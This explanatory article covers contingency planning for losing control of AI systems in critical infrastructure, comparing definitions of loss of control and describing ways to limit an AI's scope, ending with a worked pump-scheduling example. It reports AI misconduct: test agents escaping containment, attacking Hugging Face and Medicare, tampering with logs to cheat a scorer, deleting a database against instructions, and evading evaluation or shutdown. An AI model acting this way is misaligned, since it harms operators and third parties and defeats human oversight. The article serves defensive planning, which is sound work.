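# Contingency planning for loss of control over AI systems in critical infrastructure

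## AI in critical infrastructure and the idea of a contingency plan

Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would seriously harm a country's security, economy, health or safety, such as power grids, water works, railways, payment systems and communications networks. The companies and public bodies that run these systems have begun to hand some decisions to AI, and nobody can yet guarantee that an AI system will stay under human control. A contingency plan for loss of control is what an operator arranges in advance in case people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop the AI. Writers differ on how severe and lasting that condition must be to count as loss of control. In the plan, the operator decides where it uses AI and what the AI may access, and prepares staff to notice a loss of control, keep the service going without the AI, shut the AI down and restore normal operation.

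### Critical infrastructure and operational technology

The U.S. Code's *Critical infrastructures protection*, which dates from 2001, defines critical infrastructure as physical or virtual systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that losing them "would have a debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, public health or safety, or any combination of these. This test is hard to apply. The Congressional Research Service's report *Critical Infrastructure* lists defining and identifying such systems among four areas of enduring concern.

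The same statute sets a policy that any disruption be "rare, brief, geographically limited in effect, manageable, and minimally detrimental". Only "rare" is about prevention, while the other terms describe a disruption that has already started.

The European Union's NIS2 directive (2022), a cybersecurity law, lists eleven critical sectors in its first annex: energy, transport, banking, financial market infrastructure, health, drinking water, waste water, digital infrastructure, business-to-business IT services, public administration and space. A second annex adds seven "other critical sectors": post and couriers, waste management, chemicals, food, some kinds of manufacturing, digital providers and research. The first annex includes cloud and data centre providers, which means that much of the hardware AI runs on is itself critical infrastructure.

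In all these sectors, the computers that can do physical damage are called operational technology, or OT. The US standards institute NIST, in its glossary entry *operational technology* (2016), defines OT as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment, either by sensing changes or by directly causing them. OT includes pump controllers and railway signals but not billing systems.

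Engineers often use the Purdue Model to divide a plant's systems into levels. Sensors and valves are at level 0, and the small industrial computers that drive them are at level 1. Level 2 holds the supervisory software and screens for one process, level 3 holds those for a whole site, and levels 4 and 5 are the business network. In CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), nine security agencies from seven countries applied the model to AI. They found predictive machine learning typically at levels 0 to 3. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are typically at levels 4 and 5, where they sometimes work on data exported from the plant.

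### Four roles for AI

In the mildest role, the AI advises and a person decides. The California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's high-voltage grid, receives many requests to take lines and generators out of service for maintenance. Its staff must check each one, because a wrong entry can cause trouble in real-time operation. In 2025 it began a pilot with the software firm OATI. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, describes a language-model tool that flags anomalies in new requests, identifies the affected transmission paths, and recommends next steps based on written procedures and similar past cases. Operators make the final decision. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, the team tested the tool's four component agents one at a time because AI systems can hallucinate,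 and it wanted to find such errors before the product was finished.

An AI system that only gives advice can still do harm. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Australia's national science agency, describes a hypothetical case in which an attacker corrupts a source that a grid operator's AI assistant relies on for its answers. The assistant recommends a switching action that looks right but is unsafe. A human operator, short of time and worn down by alarms, approves it because it seems to follow procedure. The action puts neighbouring systems under stress, and other tools keep reusing the same bad information.

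At the next level, the AI sets targets for conventional controllers. When a power company dispatches generators, for example, it decides which units run and at what output, and each plant's controls then hold the unit to that output. Larson (2026), in *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments*, reports savings at two US power companies of $20 million from dispatch optimization and up to $100,000 an hour from forecasting. These savings alone do not show whether the AI advises or sets targets. It advises if a dispatcher reads and approves its schedule, but it sets targets if the schedule goes straight to the plants, where a bad schedule takes effect unless somebody catches it. A utility can move from the first arrangement to the second by removing the approval step, without changing the model.

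At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several coordinated AI agents "directly and autonomously control" acid gas removal, according to Yokogawa (2025), the Japanese automation company that built the system. This step uses a solvent called amine to strip corrosive gases out of raw natural gas. The EU's energy sector list includes gas treatment plants, so this is critical infrastructure by the European definition. The agents learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error against a score. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* reports that Yokogawa built a simulator of the plant, trained the agents on it and evaluated their reliability. Yokogawa then connected them to the production control system so that the plant's existing safety functions still applied, and extended their control in three phases. Cook (2025) reports 10 to 15% less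 amine and steam use and about 5% less power use. The evidence for the system so far comes largely from the vendor, and it concerns a narrow program that runs one chemical process.

In the newest role, an AI agent holds its own login credentials, acts under its own identity and chooses its own steps toward a goal. Six agencies from five countries describe such systems in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Agents prove their identity with secret keys or tokens, so anyone who steals a key can do whatever the agent is permitted to do. An agent can also cause harm without any theft. In one of the agencies' examples, an agent whose goal is to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because they require reboots. In another, someone outside the privileged IT group tells a patching agent to install an update and clean up the firewall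 logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

There is little public information about this role in physical operations. The most direct account is Dragos' *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026), in which the company's head, Robert Lee, reports serious conversations about using agentic AI to make decisions in battery, solar and wind farms and in mining, and some early deployments. He names no operators and does not say whether the agents hold their own credentials. Dragos sells security monitoring for OT, and Lee recommends its product in the essay, so he has a commercial reason to emphasize the danger. The six agencies, which have no product to sell, also describe agents as increasingly at work in critical infrastructure.

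AI's most common role in critical infrastructure is advising. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, noted in a 2024 workshop report that operators had used AI for prediction and anomaly detection for many years. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, lists maintenance priorities and demand forecasts as current uses at power utilities, and says that inconsistent or unauditable output is holding back wider deployment. Direct control is uncommon. The nine agencies mention only that some modern controllers run small pre-trained models, for tasks such as balancing loads or keeping equipment in a known safe state. Agents that act on physical equipment appear to be the rarest. It is hard to tell how common target-setting is, because outsiders seldom know whether a person approves the AI's schedule. This ranking is based on official guidance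 and the trade press, and a full count of deployments could change it.

The use of AI in critical infrastructure appears to be growing. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Energy Department is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. PJM, the largest US grid operator, held a summit in October 2026 on applying AI to its own work (Khan, 2026, *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*). New York has audited its utilities' use of AI and sees risk in a "growing dependency", according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. Lee attributes the pace of adoption to pressure from boards and investors, and says companies would adopt the same products far less eagerly if they weren't called AI.

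### Dependence in both directions

The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, published *Load-Bearing*, a study of this growing reliance, on December 3, 2026. In it, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that AI and critical infrastructure depend on each other. Operators increasingly need AI to manage the energy grid, keep transport safe and protect communications networks. AI needs data centers, which need power, water and telecommunications.

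Planning is awkward when AI and infrastructure depend on each other. If a blackout cuts off the data center that runs a grid company's AI restoration software, the company needs that software to restore power, but the software can't run until the data center has power again, and a backup tool in the same cloud wouldn't help.

Pendleton and colleagues want remedies now because fixing a problem or reversing course will become harder, and may become prohibitively expensive, as AI models develop and operators build them into more of their systems. They also expect AI to gradually displace human labor, leaving fewer people able to step in. The present boom, with hundreds of billions of dollars in expected private investment, gives companies the means and the incentive to pay for resilience, but Pendleton and colleagues do not expect this opportunity to last.

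One precedent for AI in critical infrastructure is the internet. Utilities began connecting their systems to it in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. Those who draw this comparison think the stakes are higher with AI. A failed model at a bank may trigger an unneeded fraud alert, while a failed control system at a utility may cut off power or water. The comparison is fair, but it can't be used to estimate how many years are left. The argument about labor is stronger. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. After those skills are lost, switching the AI off for any reason is disruptive.

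### Prevention and contingency planning

Prevention includes everything that makes a loss of control less likely, such as alignment (making an AI system's aims match what people intend), testing before deployment, and security against hijackers. Contingency planners assume that all of this has failed. Power companies prepare for storms in both ways. They trim the trees near their lines, and they keep spare poles and repair crews for the lines that come down anyway. Restricting what an AI system may access serves both purposes. It makes a loss of control less likely, and it belongs in a contingency plan because it can still limit the harm when the AI misbehaves.

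Emergency managers usually work in a cycle of preparation, detection, containment, recovery and review. A hypothetical water company that lets an AI system set the pressure targets for its pumps would prepare by recording normal pressures, setting limits beyond which the pumps return to their old program, and having its crews practise running the pumps by hand. CISA and its partners recommend both recording a known good state and setting thresholds for returning to non-AI systems.

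Detection begins when a gauge that does not depend on the AI shows pressure rising in one district. The logs help if they record the AI's commands under an identity separate from any human user's, as the agencies also advise. To contain the problem, operators cut the link between the AI and the pump controllers, so the AI can no longer move water even if it is still running somewhere.

Recovery takes longer. The company runs the pumps on their old program, inspects the mains, restores settings from a backup and only then decides whether to reconnect the AI. In the review it looks for the cause and rewrites the plan, which starts the cycle again. Lee, of Dragos, thinks many companies would have little chance of finding the cause because they do not monitor their OT networks. An expert whom Wilden quotes similarly worries that most utilities could not reconstruct an AI system's inputs, actions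 and reasons.

A contingency plan depends heavily on how quickly operators can respond. Thapa and colleagues propose judging AI deployments partly by the time between detection and containment. If rising pressure can burst a main in ten minutes, and the company needs fifteen to notice the problem and cut the link, the main will burst however good the rest of the plan is. This is why the nine agencies urge caution with AI that acts directly on controls, where a problem can escalate before operators know about it.

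### Limiting scope and preparing for consequences

The strategy is to limit an AI system's deployment scope and to prepare for the consequences of failure through the emergency cycle. Deployment scope means the task and setting the system works in, the channels through which it can affect the world, and its permission to use them. Thapa and colleagues call a similar pattern of limits "bounded deployment" and include in it isolation from other systems, ways to roll back a change, and points where a human must approve. The water company could limit scope by giving its AI no connection to the chlorine dosing equipment, and could prepare by running drills in manual operation. Each part makes the other easier, since the company need not rehearse for an AI that poisons the supply if the AI cannot reach the chlorine.

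People propose contingency plans while alignment is unreliable because a good test record is weaker evidence of reliability for an AI agent than for a pump. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may behave differently when being evaluated and may bypass instructions to reach a goal. Some AI systems have shown strategic deception, which can include misrepresenting their own actions to avoid a shutdown. Emergencies, when a grid operator most needs good decisions, add another difficulty. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) argues that AI systems built for statistically predictable uncertainty struggle with cascading failures and crises that go beyond their training assumptions.

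Mark Bailey, who teaches at the US National Intelligence University, argues in HSToday's *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem* that perfect control is unattainable and that operators should build systems that limit the consequences of the AI's errors and recover quickly.

Another advantage is that much of the plan works whatever the cause. A crew that can run the pumps by hand is useful if the AI has pursued the wrong goal, if an attacker has taken it over, or if its vendor has gone bankrupt overnight, a case Lee wants companies to prepare for. This overlap is limited, because a deceptive agent might resist containment in a way that a vendor's bankruptcy does not.

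In voluntary official guidance, nine agencies call incidents inevitable and tell operators to add steps for bypassing or replacing a failed AI system to their emergency procedures. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that organisations should use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but on the same page they report that agents increasingly support mission-critical work in infrastructure and defence.

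## What counts as losing control

The staff who carry out a contingency plan need to know which events it covers. If "loss of control" includes every wrong answer from a chatbot, they will get so many alarms that they stop taking the plan seriously, but if it means only a catastrophe, they may act too late. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study from the research institute RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, and they urge governments to agree on a definition.

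### Three definitions

In the RAND study, loss of control means situations in which "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. General-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots, can do many kinds of tasks.

The European Union's definition, in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (drafting led by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), covers the risk that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It also lists possible origins of that risk, such as deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed. The code is voluntary, as CSET notes, and helps developers of general-purpose models comply with the EU's AI Act. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes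 the definition in full.

The third definition comes from the *International AI Safety Report*, to which more than 100 experts contributed. The 2026 edition describes general-purpose AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible" (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

The definitions differ on whether loss of control depends on how hard it is to recover. Under the EU code, people who cannot direct a model for ten minutes have arguably lost control of it for that time, even if they regain it easily. The RAND definition does not mention recovery. The *International AI Safety Report* requires that recovery be extremely costly or impossible. Its 2025 edition had required "no clear path to regaining control", and Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, pointed out that this left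 unclear whether cases where recovery is hard but possible would count. The new wording makes clear that such cases count.

The definitions also differ on harm. RAND's includes it, though the harm need only be potentially catastrophic. The EU definition does not mention harm. Stix and colleagues argue that it still leaves out small incidents, because the code treats loss of control as a "systemic risk", which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. A bill in the US House of Representatives, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down dangerous models. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), loss of control is one possible trigger, separate from harms such as at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage.

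All three definitions cover only general-purpose AI, so they exclude narrow programs that control physical equipment directly, such as the agents that run gas treatment at Aramco's Fadhili plant. No failure of those agents could count as loss of control. The restriction makes sense for a government worried about AI that deceives people or copies itself, since a program that regulates solvent flow can do neither, but a narrow program can still do damage faster than anyone can stop it. A plant operator would do better to apply the EU code's test, whether people can still reliably direct, modify or shut down the system, to every AI system on the site.

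### Grading by severity and persistence

Stix and colleagues deal with the disagreement by dividing loss of control into degrees. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions. They then tried to estimate the economic cost of each outcome, but only 12 scenarios had enough detail.

They wanted to place each scenario on a graph with two axes. Severity is how many people the event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes both stopping the AI from doing more and halting whatever it has already set off. Neither has a natural unit, so they used economic cost for both and converted it to a score:

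score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(550 trillion)

A cost of $1 scores 0, and a cost of $550 trillion, the figure used for the most extreme outcomes, scores 100. Each tenfold increase in cost adds about 6.8 points.

The lower boundary for loss of control comes from the US government's Strategic National Risk Assessment of 2011, which set the amount of damage that makes an event a national concern. For a cyberattack on data, the figure was $1 billion, or about $1.4 billion after inflation, which scores 62. Events below this line are deviations, which do limited harm and are easy to stop. Bounded loss of control lies above the line and does great harm, but people can end it, perhaps with heavy losses. Strict loss of control, the highest category, is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

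Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four were strict. None was a deviation, and the least expensive cost $30 billion. Two of the eight involved disruption of critical infrastructure. Stix and colleagues explain the bounded category with another scenario, in which an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems and work at hospitals and ports slows drastically. People eventually take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow.

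The three categories are useful, but the numbers behind them are weak. Stix and colleagues call their axes arbitrary and their proxy imperfect, and say that none of the boundaries is exact. Half of the cost estimates rest on their own rough calculations. They used the same cost figure for severity and persistence, so every scenario on their graph falls on a diagonal line. The graph therefore cannot show an AI system that does little damage but is very hard to stop, which operators would want to know about early.

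The same US assessment set a lower threshold, $100 million, for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. If an AI system caused a power cut that cost $500 million, it would count as a deviation under the $1.4 billion threshold, but a cyberattack that did the same damage would count as a national event under the $100 million one. The lower threshold seems better for a power company.

Stix and colleagues infer from the absence of low-damage scenarios that "loss of control" does not cover the AI failures that already happen. This is weak evidence, because people who write scenarios about advanced AI tend to choose dramatic ones. Stix and colleagues add that some small deviations may be early warnings of worse ones, and that it can be hard to say when control was lost.

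### Accidental and adversarial loss of control

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, starts from the definition in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* and separates cases where regaining control is "extremely costly" from those where it is "impossible". If regaining control is impossible, a response plan is no use, and the only option is to prevent the loss of control by strengthening systems beforehand. Response plans are for the extremely costly cases, which he divides into adversarial and accidental. Two equally costly incidents can need different handling if their causes differ.

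In an adversarial loss of control, an AI system intentionally works to undermine human control, as a power-seeking agent might. An accidental loss of control results from how people and systems interact. For example, several AI systems might interact too fast for people to oversee, or compete automatically for a resource such as energy or financial liquidity and use it up before anyone can intervene. A society might also depend on AI for so long that it loses the skills to manage without it, or can no longer agree to switch it off.

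He separates accidents from adversaries because an adversary adapts to the response, while an accident ends when somebody breaks the link that drives it. He therefore recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents and deliberate, escalating restrictions for adversaries.

Gruetzemacher's category of accidents is wider than the definition he starts from. Bengio and colleagues distinguish active loss of control from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they stop exercising control, but they discuss only the active kind. Gruetzemacher includes both. He is right to do so for infrastructure, because a utility whose staff have forgotten how to run the pumps is in trouble whatever the AI's aims are.

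The division is harder to use during an emergency, because responders would have to know what an AI system intends. For example, the security agencies describe an agent that disables updates to maximize uptime. It undermines its operators' control, but only as a side effect of a goal they gave it. Gruetzemacher accepts that some cases overlap. His reasoning suggests that it would be more practical to check whether the system finds a way around the first countermeasure. If it does, responders should treat it as an adversary, whatever it was trying to achieve.

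### The view from safety engineering

Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and similar industries worried about control long before they used AI. Barrett and colleagues apply one of these engineers' methods, the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), which treats an organization and its machines as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller sends commands through actuators to a physical process, and sensors send data back to the controller. The controller is meant to keep the process within limits called safety constraints, and control is lost when the process leaves those limits.

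Engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a four-step technique, to look for ways this could happen. They list the losses they want to avoid and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them, draw the control loops, identify commands that would be unsafe, and work out why a controller might send one.

At the hypothetical water company whose AI sets pressure targets for the pumps, the loss would be a burst main, and the constraint would be a maximum pressure. Suppose a gauge sticks at a low reading. The AI raises the pressure, as its developers trained it to, and the main bursts. The operator doesn't intervene because the control room screen shows the same reading. Neither the AI nor the pumps malfunctioned, and a test of the AI alone would have found nothing wrong. The control loop failed because the AI and the operator both relied on one gauge. Barrett and colleagues stress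 that an AI system can work as its developers trained it to and still lead to harm.

Under STAMP, a loss of control need not be permanent or catastrophic, and the AI need not be general-purpose. This makes the method good for finding weak points in a plant but less useful for deciding when to declare an AI emergency, since a valve that rusts open also breaks a safety constraint. Barrett and colleagues developed their version for a simple loop with one controller. They have not fully covered systems with several AI agents, and they leave open whether the method would work for AI at least as capable as people.

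### A deleted database

Stix and colleagues describe a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after its user had told it not to change anything. This is a loss of control under a literal reading of the EU code, because the user could not reliably direct the agent, but not under the *International AI Safety Report*, because regaining control was simple. Stix and colleagues class it as a deviation, which seems right for an isolated database. The same error in a database of valve settings at a chemical plant could be far more serious, even though the agent would be no harder to stop.

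### The OpenAI incidents of 2026

The incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is harder to classify. The main first-hand account is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software, with reduced safeguards and in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models got out, compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data. Nobody had told them to do this. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that the models were "hyperfocused" on finding solutions to the test.

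Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it on its own systems and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI's security alert came on July 19, eleven days after the agents had regained internet access. An internal team had noticed forbidden internet use in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant it was. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It stopped the test runs and deactivated the internal research model that had driven most of the activity.

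OpenAI lost control by the EU code's test, because for days it was not directing its models. It could have stopped them at any time, but it did not know that it needed to. Recovery was not extremely costly as the *International AI Safety Report* uses the term, although OpenAI says the safety work afterwards caused significant cost and delay to its research. Nothing in its account suggests damage close to $1.4 billion, so the incident was a deviation by cost. But a deviation is supposed to be easy to stop, and this one went on for more than a week across two companies' systems. Apollo's graph cannot show this kind of event, which combines modest harm with considerable persistence.

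The incident isn't clearly accidental or adversarial either. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes a review by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board to help each other cheat on the test, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They tried to hide their cheating from the automatic scorer, partly by tampering with logs, but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. So they were adversaries of the scoring system but mostly indifferent to human control. Hugging Face's defenders still needed the adversarial response because the agents they faced adapted.

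OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" showing that loss-of-control incidents are now possible. That is a cautious label. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems showed the relevant abilities only in rudimentary forms and in laboratory settings. By July, agents were using some of those abilities against another company's live servers.

A month before the Hugging Face incident, an OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it accessed both public and non-public files, and *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026) reports that it was working on a health research task. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, 2026,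 *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*). OpenAI took months to disclose the breach, which angered officials, according to *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been affected.

Judged by its known harm, the Medicare breach was a deviation. It also exposes a gap in the definitions, which do not specify whose control matters. OpenAI could have stopped the agent. The Australian government could block it from the portal but could not direct it or shut it down, and the same was true of Hugging Face. An infrastructure operator can therefore be harmed by a loss of control over an AI system it never installed, and limits on its own AI will not protect it.

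OpenAI's agents also hijacked a German wiki. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. The company classed the incident as misalignment, meaning that an AI system failed to follow human intentions. It also argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. Without one, outsiders cannot tell how common such incidents are.

### A misconfigured grid controller

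Suppose an AI system sets output targets for power stations, and an engineer enters a transmission line's limit as 900 megawatts instead of 600. The AI sends 850 megawatts down the line. The line overheats and disconnects, its load shifts to neighbouring lines, and a city loses power. An operator then finds the wrong number and corrects it, and the AI keeps to the new limit.

Under STAMP, this would be a loss of control because the line exceeded its safe limit. Under the EU code's test, it is an ordinary breakdown because the operator could correct the AI throughout. The cost of the blackout does not determine whether control was lost. A $6 billion blackout would score 66 on Apollo's scale, well inside the range for bounded loss of control, even though the AI remained under human direction.

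The same typing error could count as a loss of control under the EU code's test if the AI acts too quickly for the operator to intervene. If the AI sends new targets every few seconds, and the operator needs ten minutes to find the error and has no quick way to disconnect the AI, nobody can reliably correct or stop it during those ten minutes.

### Dependence that nobody can end

In the slowest case, people lose control of an AI that works as intended. A power company might use an AI to balance the grid for fifteen years, during which the engineers who could do the work by hand retire and the company scraps its old control software. The AI still follows every instruction and would shut down if told to, but nobody can give that order without causing a blackout.

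Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their grading because its outcome is so uncertain, though they expect society as a whole to drift toward a similar state of vulnerability. The definition in the *International AI Safety Report* does not fit well either, because someone still controls the AI in the usual sense, even though ending the dependence would be extremely costly. The EU code fits better if "the ability to shut down" means an ability people could use in practice. An operator should read it that way, because an off switch that the company cannot afford to use gives it no protection if the AI later misbehaves.

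### Misuse, cyberattack and ordinary breakdown

In misuse, a person with a harmful aim directs an AI system and the system obeys, so someone is still in control. Bengio and colleagues accordingly classify loss of control as a type of malfunction, separate from malicious use. They add that someone could deliberately build or instruct an AI system to undermine human control. That would begin as misuse and become a loss of control once that person could no longer stop the system.

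An event can be both a cyberattack and a loss of control, because "cyberattack" describes what happens to the victim's computers. The intrusion at Hugging Face, for example, happened because OpenAI's models had left their test. If a criminal steals the credentials of a utility's AI agent, the utility loses control of the agent, but the *International AI Safety Report* would not count this as a loss of control because the criminal controls the agent, so it is not "outside anyone's control". Whether the agent has been stolen or is pursuing the wrong goal, the utility has to cut it off from its equipment. The repair differs, because new credentials may keep a thief out but will not correct the agent's goal.

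An ordinary breakdown is a fault that people can still correct, for example by restarting the AI, replacing it or switching it off. It becomes a loss of control when those remedies stop working or work too slowly to prevent the harm. An ordinary breakdown can do more damage than a loss of control, as the misconfigured grid controller shows.

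## Limiting where AI is used and what it may do

An operator can limit beforehand how much damage an AI system can do, whatever makes it fail. Stix and colleagues describe a method for doing this that works through the three parts of deployment scope: the deployment context, the affordances and the permissions.

Stix and colleagues would in principle prefer to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities and restrict only those that have them, but they think this is not practical yet. Researchers do not agree on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control, which smaller skills make them up, or how strong they must be. They also have no accepted way to judge several moderate capabilities together. A water company does not need to resolve these questions to find out which of its controllers the AI can reach.

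The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports the same choice. It lists three conditions for a loss of control: an AI system must be capable of undermining human control, must tend to use that capability, and must work in an environment that gives it the opportunity. An operator that buys its AI from a developer can do little about the system's capabilities or tendencies, but it largely decides the environment. The report describes environments by how critical they are, what access the AI has and what permissions it holds, which matches the scheme of Stix and colleagues almost exactly. For example, an AI system with access to cloud computing has opportunities to set up new computers for itself or copy itself elsewhere, which a customer service chatbot lacks.

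### Classifying the context and tracing cascades

A deployment context combines a task with a setting, and both affect the risk. An AI system that transcribes old documents for an army carries far less risk than one that helps the same army choose targets. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction would probably do severe harm and if conditions such as great complexity or little time to respond would help it spread. The label does not mean that a malfunction is more likely. They count critical infrastructure, the military and AI research among high-stakes settings.

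Their checklist also asks whether an affordance or permission would make an ordinary context high-stakes. For example, an AI tool that summarizes maintenance reports at a power company is fairly harmless until someone gives it a login to the control system to look up readings.

The next step is to trace how a failure could spread to other systems, including those that use no AI. Stix and colleagues recommend threat modelling, in which people list what could go wrong and what would follow, and red teaming, in which they try to make it go wrong. In one scenario they studied, by Kalra and Boudreaux, AI systems impose blackouts to balance the grid. People buy batteries, which adds to demand, so the AI systems take over power plants and slow down battery production. Stix and colleagues estimate the cost at about $0.8 trillion to $3.7 trillion, assuming that 5 to 15% of electricity demand in the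 EU and US goes unmet for three months. The scenario is speculative, but its loop through battery sales and production would not appear on a diagram of the grid alone. Sharma and Pursiainen name electricity and communications as the sectors that most often pass failures on to others.

Deployers should reject some uses of AI at this stage. Stix and colleagues would reject direct AI control of nuclear weapons whatever the benefits and safeguards. Under their checklist, a deployer turns down any other use only if the remaining risks outweigh the benefits. They do not say whether any infrastructure use should be ruled out regardless of its benefits. A reasonable rule for a utility would be to refuse any use in which the AI could do irreversible harm before a device independent of the AI could stop it.

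### Removing affordances and cutting permissions

The operator removes each affordance that the task doesn't need. For each one that remains, the operator lists every action it makes possible and uses permissions to block the harmful ones. For example, an AI system might be able to open a social media site but have permission only to read posts.

Stix and colleagues consider an AI assistant that manages someone's email. The proposed design gives it internet access and lets it delete messages, but it needs neither, because the user can supply the facts for a reply and archiving messages clears the inbox just as well. The assistant does need some files and the calendar, so Stix and colleagues would let it attach files only from one folder that the user fills, and see when the user is busy but not why. They leave out attacks by outsiders, such as an email with hidden instructions for the assistant,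 so an operator would have to consider those separately.

Permissions follow the principle of least privilege, a standard rule in computer security that gives each user or program only the rights it needs for its task. The operator also has to consider how much oversight it loses by granting each permission, since an AI system that is allowed to run any code on a machine can act without anyone knowing. A capable AI might also persuade its users to grant it more permissions, so Stix and colleagues ask deployers to consider whether the AI should be able to request access at all.

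Strict permissions can be enforced quickly enough for live operations. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes a system that governed more than 20 AI agents in cloud infrastructure for eight months. The agents had no authority of their own, so each action required authority delegated by a person and had to pass five layers of permissions. The checks took less than four milliseconds, and no agent made an unauthorized change. Requiring delegated authority could also have stopped the patching agent that deleted firewall logs in the security agencies' example, because the person who asked had no right to delete them. However, the result comes from the system's own builders, and it doesn't count any harm that agents did within their permissions.

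Stix and colleagues want the whole exercise repeated at set intervals and whenever the risk changes, for instance when a more capable model replaces the old one. Many operators could miss such a replacement, because a vendor can change the model in a routine update while the product keeps its name and permissions. Stix and colleagues also acknowledge that limits make an AI system less useful, so there will be pressure to loosen them, and that a much more capable AI might get around them.

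### An AI that schedules a city's pumps

Suppose a water utility wants an AI system to choose when its pumps run, so that it can buy electricity when prices are low. The utility supplies a city of 100,000 people. Three pumps, each moving 700 cubic metres an hour, lift treated water to a tank on a hill, and the water runs down to the taps by gravity. The tank is 5 metres deep and has a floor area of 2,000 square metres, and the utility keeps the bottom 1.5 metres for fighting fires. Customers use 400 cubic metres an hour at night and 1,600 during a three-hour evening peak. These figures are illustrative.

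The context is high-stakes because a failure could leave the city without water, but the water would run out slowly. If the AI switched off every pump at the evening peak, the water level in the tank would fall by 0.8 metres an hour. Starting from 4 metres, it would take about three hours to reach the fire reserve.

To trace cascades, the utility lists who depends on the tank, such as the hospital, the fire brigade and any data center that uses the water for cooling. It also checks how its pumps affect others. If 200 utilities used the same scheduler, and it started half a megawatt of pumps at each of them in the same minute because electricity was cheap, demand on the grid would suddenly rise by 100 megawatts. Starting each utility's pumps at a random minute would avoid this.

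The vendor proposes to give the AI internet access for weather forecasts and power prices, a login to the control system, and an email account for contacting staff. The utility refuses all three. One of its own servers can fetch the forecasts and prices, the AI can work from a copy of the plant's data, and the staff can read its schedule on a screen. The remaining scope looks like this:

| Item | What the AI may do | What enforces the limit |
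|---|---|---|
| Tank level, flows, pump status | Read a copy that refreshes every minute | A link that carries data out of the control network but not in |
| Power prices and weather | Read files from the utility's server | The AI has no internet connection |
| Pump schedule | Choose on or off for each pump in 48 half-hour slots | A gateway that rejects any other kind of message |
| Pump starts | Start each pump up to twice an hour, with five minutes between any two starts | Timers in the pump controllers |
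| Tank level | Plan for 2.5 to 4.5 metres | A backup controller that takes over at 1.8 and 4.7 metres |
| Pressure at the pumps | Read only | A switch that cuts power to the motors at a fixed pressure |
| Chlorine dosing, alarm settings, backup controller, logs of its own commands | Nothing | No cable or account connects the AI to them |

The AI outputs only 144 yes-or-no choices a day, plus any revisions. It can still choose badly, or even maliciously, but if the devices in the right-hand column work, the worst it can do is waste electricity, wear out the motors a little faster and hold the tank lower than it should. It cannot poison the water or erase the record of what it did. It also cannot ask for wider access, because the gateway cannot carry such a request.

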